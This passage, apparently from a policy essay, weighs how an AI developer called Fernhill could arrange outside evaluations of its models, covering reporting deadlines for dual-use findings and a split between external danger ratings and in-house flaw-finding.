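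It would also need a fast way to report dangerous findings. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require outside evaluators to tell the developer about dual-use abilities within a set number of hours. A public body with ties to an intelligence agency might want to keep some flaws secret. A non-profit would still need Fernhill's permission to test unreleased models.

Fernhill could divide the work. An outside body would judge how dangerous the model is as a whole, because customers can't easily check that judgement and it could delay a profitable release. Fernhill's researchers would keep looking for individual flaws and helping makers repair them. The researchers would still need a barrier, but maintainers could correct the researchers' ratings.
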